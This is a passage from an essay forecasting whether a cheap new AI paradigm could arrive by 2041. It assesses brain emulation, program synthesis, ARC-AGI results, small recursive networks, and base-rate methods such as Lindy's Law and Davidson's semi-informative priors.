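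A trained controller can make almost any brain model look lifelike. Two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bingni Brunton and colleagues showed that a network based on a roundworm's wiring could operate a fly's body, as The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* reports. Realistic walking is therefore poor evidence that a model reproduces the fly's brain. The same caution applies to the versions members of the public made after the September map came out. One appeared to play the rhythm game Beat Saber, but Mineault reports that its creator had trained it heavily on one song and that it could not play others.

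### The limiting step

Brain wiring is becoming much cheaper to map. In 2023, the Wellcome Trust estimated that mapping a mouse connectome would take up to 17 years and that human proofreading alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released tracing software that reduces this proofreading about 80-fold. Schons, who led the work on the emulation report, now sees a way to map a mouse brain in about five years for $100 million. A human brain has over 1,000 times as many neurons, and by simply scaling up, he estimates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion.

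Working out how each cell behaves is harder, because a connectome shows how many synapses join two neurons but not how strong or fast they are. Researchers could fill these gaps by recording every neuron, but Zanichelli and colleagues think physical constraints will make this extremely difficult in whole mammalian brains for the foreseeable future. The alternative, which Schons calls speculative, is to infer a neuron's behaviour from its shape and chemistry. Researchers would first have to learn how to do that in small animals.

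Critics of emulation often cite the roundworm, because researchers have had its wiring diagram for 40 years and still have no faithful model. Schons replies that the worm's neural activity is unusually hard to record because it twists so much as it moves. That is a fair defence of the method, but it also confirms that a wiring diagram is not enough without recordings.

Learning makes the problem worse. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a memo on the LessWrong forum, points out that nearly all current models have fixed synapses. An emulation of this kind might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but could not form new memories. To find the rules by which synapses change, researchers would have to follow individual synapses for hours or days, but the methods that show them clearly enough destroy the tissue.

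### Whether emulation could arrive by 2041

Schons expects an accurate emulation of a fly or a young fish within three to eight years, given about $100 million. He suggests about $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s. He calls these figures optimistic and says the human emulation could cost ten times as much and arrive 20 to 50 years later. His human budget is lower than the $100 billion he calculates for the wiring alone, so it depends on costs falling further.

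Running the emulation would be expensive as well. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University simulated 86 billion simple neurons on 14,000 graphics cards, at 1/120 of real speed. They had to guess the wiring from a coarse MRI scan. Schons estimates that a human emulation would need about 20,000 modern cards, mainly to hold and move the data. At $2 an hour per card, one emulated person would cost $40,000 an hour. If prices halved every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, the cost would fall to about $600 an hour by 2041. An emulation would cost much more than Carlsmith's estimate implies because it copies the brain's machinery without the shortcuts that understanding it would allow.

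A human emulation would easily pass the first and third tests, because it involves neither gradient descent nor a giant training run. But it would probably come too late, since even the optimistic schedule misses 2041 by several years and requires every stage to go well. A probability of about 1% seems generous. AI might speed up the tracing and modelling, but Schons doubts that it could speed up the laboratory work as much, because chemistry and physics limit how fast that can go. An AI able to complete the whole project by 2041 would probably already be transformative.

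Brain maps might matter sooner if they helped researchers find the brain's learning algorithm, since that would not require a finished emulation. Researchers will understand the fly brain first, but the mouse brain is likely to reveal more about how people learn. Mineault notes that a fly's behaviour depends mostly on wiring that is much the same in every fly, whereas learning shapes much more of what a mammal's cortex does. On Schons's schedule, a convincing mouse emulation would leave at most about ten years to turn any discovery into a transformative system.

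## Assessing program search, probabilistic models and small reasoning networks

Other researchers look to computer programs, rather than the brain, for a way to learn with less training. A person can often work out a rule from two or three examples, and these researchers think this resembles writing a short program. Their approach has produced some of the best results on learning from very little data, and it differs from deep learning more clearly than most brain-inspired methods do. Since 2025, a second group has attracted attention with tiny neural networks that beat much larger models at certain puzzles. Both groups test their systems on the same puzzles as the developers of large language models, which makes the results easier to compare.

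### A concept as a short program

Program synthesis means getting a computer to write a program that meets some requirement. If the requirement is to reproduce a few examples, synthesis becomes a way of learning. The computer searches for a program that turns each example's input into its output, then runs that program on new inputs.

The puzzle below uses a grid of two rows and three columns. B marks a blue square, R a red one and a dot an empty one.

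| | Input, top row | Input, bottom row | Output, top row | Output, bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | B · · | B · · | · · R | · · R |
| Example 2 | B · · | · · · | · · R | · · · |
| Test | · B · | B · · | ? | ? |

Suppose the computer can combine five operations: flip the grid left to right, flip it top to bottom, rotate it by half a turn, recolour blue as red, and shift everything one column to the right. No single operation reproduces the first example, but four of the 25 two-step programs do. They combine recolouring with either the left-to-right flip or the half turn, in either order. The second example rules out the half turn, which would put the red square in the bottom row. The two remaining programs flip the grid left to right and recolour it, and both give · R · above · · R as the answer to the test.

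A three-step program that shifts the grid right twice and then recolours it also fits both examples. But it gives a different answer to the test, because one of the blue squares falls off the edge. A probabilistic model chooses between such programs by looking for the highest value of

P(program) × P(examples | program).

The first term is how probable the program was before anyone saw the examples, and the second is how probable the examples would be if the program were right. Both programs fit the examples perfectly, so the second term is the same for each. If all five operations are equally likely at every step, each extra step divides a program's probability by five, so the shorter program is more probable. This preference for short programs lets the computer learn from two examples. It helps only if the language suits the problem, since a language without a flip operation would need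 a much longer program.

The main difficulty is the search. A language with 100 operations has 100^n programs of n steps, and a computer that tests a million programs a second soon runs out of time:

| Steps | Programs | Time to test them all |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10^4 | 0.01 seconds |
| 3 | 10^6 | 1 second |
| 5 | 10^10 | 3 hours |
| 7 | 10^14 | 3 years |
| 10 | 10^20 | 3 million years |

Researchers can shorten the search with a guide that picks out plausible operations at each step, or with a better vocabulary of operations. Narrowing the choice to five operations per step would leave about 10 million ten-step programs, which would take ten seconds to search. If a few new operations made the same program three steps long, the search would take about a second.

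### Learning a character from one drawing

The high point of this approach came in 2015, when Brenden Lake, Ruslan Salakhutdinov and Joshua Tenenbaum described in *Science* a system that could learn a new handwritten character from a single drawing. It represented each character as a small program for moving a pen, which specified the strokes, their parts and where each stroke began relative to the others. Given a picture, the system searched for the pen movements that best explained it. To judge whether a second picture showed the same character, it calculated how likely those movements were to produce that picture, allowing for variation in handwriting.

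In the main test, the system saw one example of each of 20 characters from an unfamiliar alphabet and had to match a new drawing to one of them. It was wrong 3.3% of the time, compared with 4.5% for people and 8.0% for the best deep network in the comparison. It also drew new versions of characters. People who tried to tell its drawings from human ones were right 52% of the time, and guessing would give 50%.

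Much of this ability came from knowledge the system already had. Lake and his colleagues built in the assumption that people make characters out of strokes, and the system learned typical strokes from recordings of people writing 30 other alphabets. As with AXIOM and Vicarious's CAPTCHA reader, these assumptions suit only one kind of problem.

In a 2019 review, the same three researchers found that neural networks had become much better at telling characters apart, partly because people had made the test easier. The networks had improved less at related tasks, such as drawing new characters. The researchers' own method did not spread to broader problems. Lake's later experiment with video from a child's head camera used a standard neural network.

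### A system that extends its own language

DreamCoder, which Kevin Ellis and colleagues introduced in 2020, learned its own building blocks. It started with some basic operations and a set of problems, and repeated three steps:

1. It searched for programs that solved the problems, using a small neural network to suggest which operations to try.
2. It looked for pieces that several of its solutions had in common and added them to its language as new operations.
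3. It trained the network on its solutions and on random programs written in the extended language, so that the suggestions improved.

DreamCoder therefore used both ways of shortening a search. On problems about lists of numbers, for example, it learned to find the largest number, used that to find the nth largest, and used that to sort a list. The sorting program would have 32 steps if written in the original operations, and Ellis and colleagues estimated that finding it by brute force would take more than 10^72 years. DreamCoder also rediscovered 93% of 60 formulas from physics and mathematics, starting from basic operations on sequences of numbers.

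But each subject needed its own run, and people chose the basic operations and suitably graded problems for each one. If all the problems are too hard at first, the search finds no solutions for the system to build on. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) describes reliance on specialised programming languages as a general weakness of the field, because they take a lot of work to create and may not transfer to a new subject. Doing science or running a company would require a language that can describe almost anything, and writing one by hand would resemble Cyc, a decades-long attempt to write down common sense as rules.

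### Puzzles that reward efficient learning

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, created the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. He argued that skill at a task is a poor measure of intelligence, because a developer can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough data or built-in knowledge. He thought it more informative to measure how efficiently a system learns a new skill when its experience and prior knowledge are limited.

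ARC puzzles look like the one above, but with larger grids and harder rules. *BDH-CQ* (Engdahl, Kosowski and colleagues, 2026) reproduces one in which each input has two panels separated by a grey column, and the output marks the squares filled in both panels. Every puzzle has a different rule, so practising on old puzzles is of limited help. Case and Danger explain in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* that the rules use only concepts nearly everyone has, such as counting and movement, and that each puzzle gives two to six examples. People typically spend 2.3 minutes on an attempt.

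Chollet's organisation, ARC Prize, has made the test harder twice. ARC-AGI-2, from 2025, leaves out puzzles that brute-force search could solve, and most of its puzzles combine two or more rules. ARC-AGI-3, from March 2026, consists of small games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal.

Large language models now do very well on all three versions. When ARC-AGI-3 came out, every leading model scored below 1%, The Decoder reported. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 did much better when it could keep its earlier reasoning during a game. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% in a similar setup and 62.7% when it could keep only its own notes, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. GPT-6.2 Astra has since scored 100% and 70.3% in the same two setups,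 as Faisal reports in *ARC Prize 2026*, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the notes-only setup with 81.2%.

ARC Prize also runs an annual contest whose entries must run offline on modest hardware. Yi-Chia Chen won the ARC-AGI-2 part in December 2026 with 91.25%, compared with 24.03% for the previous year's winner. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another leading entry, which used four graphics cards for twelve hours. If that run covered 240 puzzles, it used an average of 12 minutes on one card per puzzle. ARC Prize put the cost of the 2025 winner at about $0.20 a puzzle.

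The table compares these results with those of other approaches, using figures from ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* and the works named above. The systems were not all tested on the same puzzles, so differences of a few points mean little.

| Version | System | Score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | Large model: GPT-5.2 Pro, December 2025 | 90.5% | $11.64 a puzzle |
| | Large model: GPT-5.6 Luna, low effort | 34.2% | $0.008 a puzzle |
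| | Small network: Tiny Recursive Model | 45% | $1.76 a puzzle |
| | Small network: Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 32% | $1.48 a puzzle |
| | Small network: BDH-CQ | 29.5% | $0.0007 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-2 | Language model that writes programs: Frieder's entry | 87.2% | About $0.20 a puzzle |
| | Network of 76 million parameters trained from scratch | 35.7% | – |
| | Program search without a network: AlexNot | 13.3% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
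| | Small network: Tiny Recursive Model | 7.8% | $2.10 a puzzle |
| | Small network: Hierarchical Reasoning Model | 2.0% | $1.68 a puzzle |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Large model: GPT-6 Astra, keeping its reasoning | 99.9% | $18,817 for the whole test |
| | Large model: GPT-6 Astra, keeping only notes | 62.7% | $26,098 for the whole test |
| | Language model that writes programs: Frieder's entry | 75.6% | Nine hours on one card |

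AlexNot, by Case and Danger, is the best recent evidence for program search on its own. It uses no neural network. Instead, it varies and recombines programs, keeps those that describe the examples most briefly, and uses hand-written pattern detectors to decide what to try. It takes 30 seconds per puzzle on an ordinary processor and scores about as well as the third-place entry in the 2025 contest, at less than a five-thousandth of the cost. When Case and Danger combined it with the 2025 winner, which is a neural network, the combined system scored 31.5% on the contest's leaderboard. Search can therefore find some answers that a network misses. But within a year of that contest, the leading entries had passed 85%, and Case and Danger don't recommend a return to systems without neural networks.

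The ARC-AGI-3 results also weaken a common argument that deep learning can't learn efficiently. ARC Prize measures how much experience a player needs to learn a game by counting the player's actions. When GPT-6 Astra could keep its reasoning, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. Chollet's colleagues had expected people to stay ahead on this measure even after AI could finish the games.

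These games have fixed rules and clear goals, as ARC Prize points out, so the result may not carry over to a new job or an unsolved scientific problem. GPT-6 Astra also had an enormous training run before it played its first game. Efficient learning after training doesn't make the training efficient, and anyone who wants to avoid the large run still needs another source for what the model learned from it.

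### How the Hierarchical Reasoning Model works

Some small networks appear to do that. In June 2025, the Singapore company Sapient Intelligence released the 27-million-parameter Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM). Guan Wang and colleagues reported that it scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 after training on only about 1,000 puzzles. They credited a brain-inspired design in which slow activity guides fast activity. Posts about HRM on X passed four million views.

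HRM solves a puzzle as follows:

1. Before training, a program makes up to 1,000 variants of each puzzle by rotating it, flipping it and swapping its colours. Every variant gets its own label.
2. The network receives one input grid and the label. It doesn't see the puzzle's other examples at this point, so during training it has to learn a set of numbers for each label that represents the rule.
3. Two modules take turns updating the network's internal state. The fast one, L, works on details for two steps, then the slow one, H, updates the overall plan. The network does this twice.
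4. The network produces a draft of the output grid and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, the internal state goes through the modules again, for up to 16 rounds in all.
5. The network answers many variants of the same puzzle. A program reverses the rotations, flips and colour swaps, and the most common answers win.

During training, gradient descent adjusts the parameters after each round to bring the draft closer to the correct grid. To save memory, Wang and colleagues pass the error back through only the last step of each module, which gives an approximate gradient.

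### What happened when ARC Prize took it apart

ARC Prize tested HRM on puzzles that are not available online and found that it scored 32%, lower than the original claim but still impressive for such a small network. Konstantin Schürholt, who works at Chollet's company, then led a series of ablations. ARC Prize's *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI* gives the results:

| Change | Effect on the score |
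|---|---|
| Replace the H and L modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size | Falls by about 5 points at most |
| Train with two rounds instead of one | Rises by 13 points |
| Train with eight rounds instead of one | Doubles |
| Train with 16 rounds but answer after one, instead of training with one | Rises by more than 15 points |
| Always run 16 rounds instead of letting the network decide when to stop | Changes by a few points |
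| Train on only the 400 test puzzles, leaving out the other 560 | Falls from 41% to 31% |
| Make 30 variants of each puzzle instead of 1,000 | Falls by about 4 points |

The brain-inspired hierarchy therefore contributed very little. Even the 5-point gap may overstate its contribution, since HRM used more computation than the transformer and nobody had tuned the transformer for the task. Most of the benefit came from repeatedly improving a draft, especially during training, a technique researchers had already tried with transformers.

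The 31% score is more important for judging sample efficiency. HRM trained on the examples that come with the test puzzles, though not on the hidden answers. This is allowed and can be a sensible way to learn. But gradient descent encoded a separate rule for each puzzle in the network's parameters, so HRM did not learn a general ability and then apply it to new puzzles. It can do nothing with a puzzle whose label it hasn't trained on. The figure of 1,000 puzzles can also mislead, because variants bring the total to almost a million. People chose the rotations and colour swaps that produce these variants, knowing that they usually leave the rule intact.

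### Even smaller networks

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau, a researcher at Samsung, removed the hierarchy. Her Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) is a single network with 7 million parameters. It keeps a draft answer and a separate working state. In each of up to 16 steps, it updates the working state several times and then uses it to improve the draft. TRM scored about 45% on ARC-AGI-1 and 8% on ARC-AGI-2, better than HRM despite being smaller and simpler.

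Later work raised doubts about the recursion too. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) found that TRM reaches most of its accuracy at the first recursive step, and that voting across 1,000 variants adds 10.75 points. TRM's score fell to zero when a blank or random label replaced the correct puzzle label. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched HRM and TRM with an ordinary small transformer, trained from scratch in an hour and a half on one gaming graphics card. Like HRM and TRM, Vakde's network learns a label for each puzzle and trains on the test puzzles' examples, which suggests that this shared procedure matters more than any of the three designs.

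CompressARC, by Isaac Liao, is an extreme version of this procedure. It trains a new 76,000-parameter network on each puzzle, using no other puzzles, and solves about 20% of ARC-AGI-1 in roughly 20 minutes per puzzle. This result shows that gradient descent can learn some rules from a handful of examples when the designer builds in suitable assumptions about grids.

The company Pathway tried to avoid retraining for every puzzle. Its Dragon Hatchling, introduced in 2025, is a network design in which few neurons are active at once and the memory changes as the network reads. According to Live Science's *New kind of AI uses a fresh approach to reasoning*, the network's creators meant it to simulate accurately how neurons connect. But Engdahl and colleagues, who mostly work at Pathway, call it "brain-inspired but not brain-imitative".

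BDH-CQ is a 150-million-parameter version of Dragon Hatchling built to solve puzzles. It reads a puzzle's examples one at a time and updates its memory after each, while its parameters stay fixed. It then works on the answer over several rounds without putting its reasoning into words. This is closer than HRM's approach to how a person learns from examples. BDH-CQ scored 29.5% on ARC-AGI-1 at $0.0007 a puzzle, about an eleventh of what GPT-5.6 Luna costs for a slightly higher score. Elsewhere the paper gives $0.00265 a puzzle for a run with the same score, which would be about a third of Luna's cost.

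Engdahl and colleagues also tested how far BDH-CQ could extend a rule. It easily extended lines further than in the examples. After seeing how to sort up to four coloured bars by height, it could usually sort five, but it sorted eight only once in 24 attempts. With an eight-bar example to learn from, it succeeded 13 times. So it had learned a method that worked on problems close to the examples, but not a general sorting procedure of the kind a program can easily express.

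In an interview for Lorica's *What Comes After Transformers?* (2026), Pathway's chief executive, Zuzanna Stamirowska, argued that transformers are badly suited to learning from experience over time. She may be right, but Engdahl and colleagues report that Pathway's design followed scaling laws like those of transformers in early experiments with 1 to 600 billion parameters. If that is right, a very capable version would probably need a very large training run too.

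### Checking a claimed breakthrough

HRM's results were real, but the explanation that made them famous was mostly wrong. Five checks help to avoid a similar mistake with the next system:

1. Compare it with an ordinary network that had the same data and as much tuning. Pathway compares BDH-CQ mainly with general-purpose language models, which can do far more than solve grid puzzles. Vakde's specialised transformer scored 44% for about $0.0017 a puzzle, including training, although it had the advantage of training on the test puzzles' examples.
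2. Look for ablations by people who did not design the system. ARC Prize could take HRM apart because Sapient had released the code. Pathway keeps BDH-CQ's exact dimensions and update rules secret. Some of the paper's co-authors, from outside the company, confirmed the score but had no access to the parameters.
3. Find out whether the system trained on the test's own puzzles. If it did, its score says little about how it would handle a problem that arrives after training.
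4. Look for help from a large model. BDH-CQ's training data includes ARC-Heavy, a collection of puzzles that language models produced by varying human-made ones. Claude helped to write AlexNot's code. Neither system needs a language model to run, but an account of what it took to build them should include that help.
5. Look for results in other subjects. HRM and TRM also solve hard Sudoku puzzles and mazes, but these are again small grids with exact answers. A billion-parameter successor, HRM-Text, has done well on tests of reading, knowledge and mathematics, according to Engdahl and colleagues. A variant of AlexNot has rediscovered equations from noisy measurements in physics, biology and business.

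HRM-Text is the most interesting of these for anyone hoping for cheaper training. But like HRM, TRM, CompressARC and Dragon Hatchling, it learns by gradient descent in a neural network. All five are therefore deep learning and fail the first test for a new paradigm. Their training is cheap largely because there is so little to learn about small coloured grids.

AlexNot and Lake's character learner pass the first test, and they need no large training run. They fail the second because neither is close to enough for transformative AI. DreamCoder is a borderline case because it uses a neural network to guide its search but stores what it learns mainly as programs.

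### When a language model proposes the programs

The most successful form of program search now uses a language model to guide it. In 2024, Ryan Greenblatt had OpenAI's GPT-4o write thousands of candidate programs for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle and tested them on the puzzle's examples. He scored 43% at about $400 a puzzle. Six months later, Jeremy Berman scored 53.6% at about $29 a puzzle by having a model revise its most promising programs over several generations. In 2025, Eric Pang added a library of useful programs that grew from puzzle to puzzle, much as DreamCoder's language did, and scored 26% on ARC-AGI-2 at about $4 a puzzle.

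Frieder's 2026 entry runs an open language model with 176 billion parameters, compressed to fit on the contest's hardware. Several copies write and test programs for the same puzzle, and another inspects their solutions and revises the answers. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the model records which rules it has confirmed and ruled out, and saves useful code for later. Its parameters don't change during a game, so everything it learns about that game is in its notes and programs.

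Large models also do this without a specially designed search. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans in each game. When it could run code, it wrote tools, including a maze solver and a program that predicted where guards would move.

Chollet seems to have been right that programs are a good way to represent a new rule learned from little experience, but this has mostly helped deep learning. A language model is trained on so much code and text that it can suggest a few sensible programs where an unguided search would have to test billions. It can also write in a general language such as Python, so nobody has to design a new language for each subject. These abilities come from a large training run, so such a hybrid fails the third test even if it solves each new problem on a few graphics cards. Its success brings forward the date in a compute-anchored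 forecast but doesn't change what the forecast measures.

A hybrid would overturn the forecast only if training its guide also took little compute. Chollet is trying to build something closer to this at Ndea, which he founded with the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop. Y Combinator lists Ndea's team size as 15. Ndea's description of itself, reproduced by Zero G Talent, calls program synthesis and deep learning equally important and compares program synthesis in 2025 to deep learning in about 2012.

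Envisioning's *symbolic descent* describes one strand of the company's work as a search for the shortest program that captures the structure of some data. Gradient descent can't improve such programs, so the method needs a new kind of search. If the method worked, it could pass the first test. Another strand stays within deep learning. Macfarlane and colleagues, who include Clément Bonnet of Ndea, train a neural network to create its own programming language and then use gradient descent to find programs in it. This removes the need to design a language by hand, which was DreamCoder's main limitation.

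If program synthesis is now where deep learning was in 2012, as Ndea suggests, it could improve enormously before 2041. Deep learning went from winning an image-recognition contest to ChatGPT in ten years, but it did so by using vastly more data and computation, and after fourteen years it has still not made the world economy grow ten times faster. Program synthesis would have to achieve more than that in about the same time without a giant training run, yet its best results so far depend on models produced by such runs.

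## Setting a base rate for a new paradigm within fifteen years

None of the methods described so far has a record of improvement that a forecaster could extend to 2041. Without such a record, forecasters often use a base rate, which is how often events of a given kind have happened in the past. The base rate here depends heavily on which events they count.

### Predicting from age

In Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (May 2026), Scott Alexander argued that the wait for a new paradigm might be short. He was responding to the many people who doubt that language models will lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at nearly every mental task, and who conclude that AGI must be far away because it would need a new paradigm. He made the simplest kind of base-rate estimate, using Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb that something will typically last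 about as long again as it has lasted already.

Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* explains the rule with geysers. Suppose a visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted ten minutes ago. An eruption in the next hour seems quite likely. If the last eruption was 100,000 years ago, one in the next hour would seem very unlikely, because the visitor would have had to arrive at the very end of an enormous wait.

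The same reasoning gives a formula. Suppose a paradigm has lasted t years, and today is equally likely to fall at any point in its life. If something replaces it within the next s years, more than t/(t + s) of its life is already over. The probability of that is

1 − t/(t + s) = s/(t + s).

The transformer is nine years old. If its successor arrives within three years, at least three quarters of its life has already passed, and the probability of that is 3/12, or 25%. For deep learning, which Alexander dates from 2010, the probability reaches 25% after a little over five years. Alexander gave the same figures of three and five years. The table extends the rule to fifteen years and adds backpropagation, which David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams popularized in 1986.

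| A shift as large as | Age in 2026 | 25% probability within | 50% probability within | Probability within 15 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The transformer (2017) | 9 years | 3 years | 9 years | 62% |
| Deep learning (2010) | 16 years | 5 years | 16 years | 48% |
| Backpropagation (1986) | 40 years | 13 years | 40 years | 27% |

The 62% is irrelevant, because a successor to the transformer could easily be another deep network that learns by gradient descent. The 48% is more relevant, but deep learning was mostly a way to make backpropagation work in larger networks. To pass the first test for a new paradigm, a method has to learn or reason in some other way, so backpropagation is the best match and 27% is the most suitable figure.

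### How far to trust the rule

The physicist Carlton Caves has criticised this kind of prediction, which the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott made famous in 1993. In *Predicting future duration from present age* (2008), Caves accepts that an observer who arrives at a random moment is equally likely to be at any point in a thing's lifetime. But he argues that once the observer knows the thing's age, the prediction depends on how long such things usually last, and the random arrival adds no information about that.

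Caves illustrates this with the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team that in 1996 had not won the World Series since 1917. Gott's rule gave them a 10% chance of winning by 2005. If they were as likely as any other team to win each year, the chance was 26%. Their win in 2005 proves little, but the second method was better because it used what people knew about baseball. Caves concludes that the rule suits only things with no identifiable time scale.

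Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the rule a firmer basis. He shows that the effect arises even if a thing has the same chance of ending every year, as long as nobody knows that chance. The longer the thing survives, the more likely it is that the chance is low. This is a fair description of a research paradigm, though Ord also notes that experiments have confirmed the effect for some categories of things and not others.

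The rule also leaves out every earlier gap between discoveries. Alexander's own list of landmarks dates the multilayer network to 1967 and modern deep learning to 2010, 43 years later. That is one shift of this size in the 59 years since 1967. At a constant rate of one per 59 years, the probability of another within fifteen years is 22%, less than half the 48% that Lindy's Law gives for deep learning. A rate based on one event is very uncertain, but it is a reason to distrust the higher estimate.

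Alexander expects the next paradigm sooner than the rule predicts, because AI has gained researchers unusually fast. New paradigms might become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ideas, but he argues that fields also gain researchers over time, which tends to keep the gap between advances roughly constant. His argument is weaker for paradigms outside deep learning, since most of the new researchers work on deep learning. François Chollet has argued that OpenAI delayed AGI by five to ten years, because the excitement about language models drew attention away from other ideas and led companies to stop publishing their best research.

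### What the rule leaves out

Lindy's Law gives the probability of any new paradigm, including one that needs large training runs. If past patterns hold, a new paradigm would need them. Astral Codex Ten points out that new paradigms have been useful because they let researchers keep scaling up after an old method had stopped benefiting from it. Deep learning and the transformer both led to much larger training runs. A brain-like learner would be an exception.

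The rule also doesn't address whether one new paradigm would be enough for transformative AI, and none has been so far. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, a written debate with a colleague called Abram, Tsvi argues that several would be needed because a very strong mind depends on many algorithmic ideas. In Tsvi's view, evolution found these ideas through a vast search with rich feedback, and people have found only a few.

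The cost of needing several discoveries is easy to calculate if they arrive at a constant but unknown rate, as in Ord's explanation. The probability of at least k of them within s years is then the original probability multiplied by itself k times:

(s/(t + s))^k.

For shifts as large as backpropagation, this gives a 27% chance of one within fifteen years, 7% of two and 2% of three. Abram replied that researchers can fix AI's shortcomings one at a time and try again whenever they fail. That is a good reason to think they will eventually succeed, but each attempt still takes time. Abram also expected AI systems to take over part of the search, which could raise all three figures.

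### Treating each year as a trial

In *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson estimates the chance of AGI directly, so he doesn't have to decide how many discoveries it needs. He imagines someone who has been isolated since AI research began in 1956 and has heard only how much effort was going into the field and that nobody had yet succeeded. He asks what probability this person should give to AGI by the end of 2036.

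He started with a rule that the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace devised to estimate the chance that the sun will rise tomorrow. He treated each year of research as a trial that might produce AGI, with the same unknown chance of success every time. After N failures in a row, the rule gives a probability of 1/(N + 2) that the next trial succeeds. There had been 64 failures by the end of 2020, so the chance for 2021 was 1/66, and the chance over the following 16 years was about 20%.

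Lindy's Law gives the same answer, since 16/(64 + 16) is also 20%. The two rules are nearly identical, so both face Davidson's main objection to Laplace's, which is that it gives a 50% chance of success in the first year, before any trials. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) calculates that, under Laplace's rule, the researchers who met in 1956 should have given AGI a 91% chance of arriving within ten years. Hardly anyone would defend that figure now, though some of those researchers were very optimistic.

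Davidson replaced the 50% with a more realistic first-year chance. He looked at how long other ambitious technologies took to develop, how often inventions transformed work and society, and how long mathematicians took to settle famous conjectures. He thought the chance lay between 1/1,000 and 1/100, and chose 1/300 as his central value. In his preferred version, each failure adds one to the denominator, so 64 failures reduce 1/300 to 1/364. The chance of AGI by 2036 is then about 4%.

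Davidson also tried counting effort instead of years. If each 1% increase in the total work done by AI researchers counts as a trial, the central estimate rises to 8%, because the field is growing fast. If each 1% increase in the computation used for the largest training run counts as a trial, the estimate rises to 15%. He combined the three versions, allowed a 10% initial chance that AGI is impossible, and arrived at a central estimate of 8%. Other inputs he found plausible gave estimates from 1% to 18%.

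The version based on computation is the wrong one for this question, because a cheap method would not depend on larger training runs. The version based on years is easy to bring up to date. There had been 70 failed trials by the end of 2026, if AGI does not arrive in the last weeks of the year. The probability of success between then and the end of 2041 depends on the first-year chance:

| First-year chance | Trials counted from 1956 | Trials counted from 2020 |
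|---|---|---|
| 1/1,000 | 1.4% | 1.5% |
| 1/300 | 3.9% | 4.7% |
| 1/100 | 8.2% | 12.5% |

These figures cover AGI by any route, including deep learning, so the probability of AGI through a new paradigm is smaller. They are also far below the 27% from Lindy's Law, mainly because AGI is much harder to achieve than a replacement for backpropagation.

Davidson's method is useful because it shows that past failures are only weak evidence. If the chance of success in the first year was 1/300, seventy years of failure lower the yearly chance only to 1/370. Someone who gives AGI well under a 5% chance must therefore have expected from the start that it would take hundreds or thousands of years.

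But Davidson deliberately left out how close researchers are to AGI. This omission matters much more in 2026 than it did in 2021, when he wrote, because language models now do a great deal of work that only people could do then. That progress is a reason to raise the estimate for AGI, but it is weak evidence about the alternatives because nearly all of it has come from deep learning. The method also depends on the chance of success in the first year of research, which nobody can measure, and Davidson described his choice as highly subjective.

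### Would somebody already have found it?

Sceptics argue that a much better way of learning would be worth trillions of dollars, so if one existed, somebody would already have found it. Cotra's market argument against cheap training was similar, but it concerned known methods rather than undiscovered ones.

Steven Byrnes concedes that very profitable technologies seldom make a sudden leap that could have happened many years earlier. His exceptions include wheels on suitcases, Bitcoin and the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025, which has more of its wood where the player usually hits the ball. These examples show that people can overlook a simple idea for a long time, but this is probably less likely in AI, where thousands of well-paid researchers are looking for improvements, than in suitcase design, where hardly anyone was.

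Byrnes's more relevant examples come from science. For decades, researchers were confused about how to infer causes from statistics, until Judea Pearl and others gave them a fairly simple framework. Physicists could not have built a nuclear chain reaction much earlier than they did, because they first had to understand the nucleus. Byrnes suggests that AI may need a similar advance in understanding. If so, the size of the reward is little help in predicting when that advance will come.

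He also pointed to the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved when he wrote in 2025, despite a $1 million prize. He thought a proof need not be extremely complicated, because many proofs that look elegant in hindsight took a great deal of work to discover. A better learning algorithm could likewise be fairly simple and still take a long time to find.

Byrnes's strongest reply is that the brain proves a better algorithm exists. Critics answer that generations of neuroscientists have studied brains without finding it. One critic saw no good reason to expect a much better paradigm within five or ten years, even if language models never lead to AGI.

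The usual response is that experiments at the scale of a human lifetime have only recently become affordable, so most of the failures since 1956 may be weak evidence. One of Byrnes's readers expected the price of such a run to fall from about $200,000 in 2025 to $30,000 by 2030, but did not think this argument alone could justify a probability above about 25% within ten years.

Davidson's framework shows roughly how much this point matters. The last column of the table above excludes every failure before 2021. This raises the estimate only from 3.9% to 4.7% with a first-year chance of 1/300, but from 8.2% to 12.5% with a chance of 1/100. The second increase is larger because someone who expected quick success should have lowered their estimate more after the failures.

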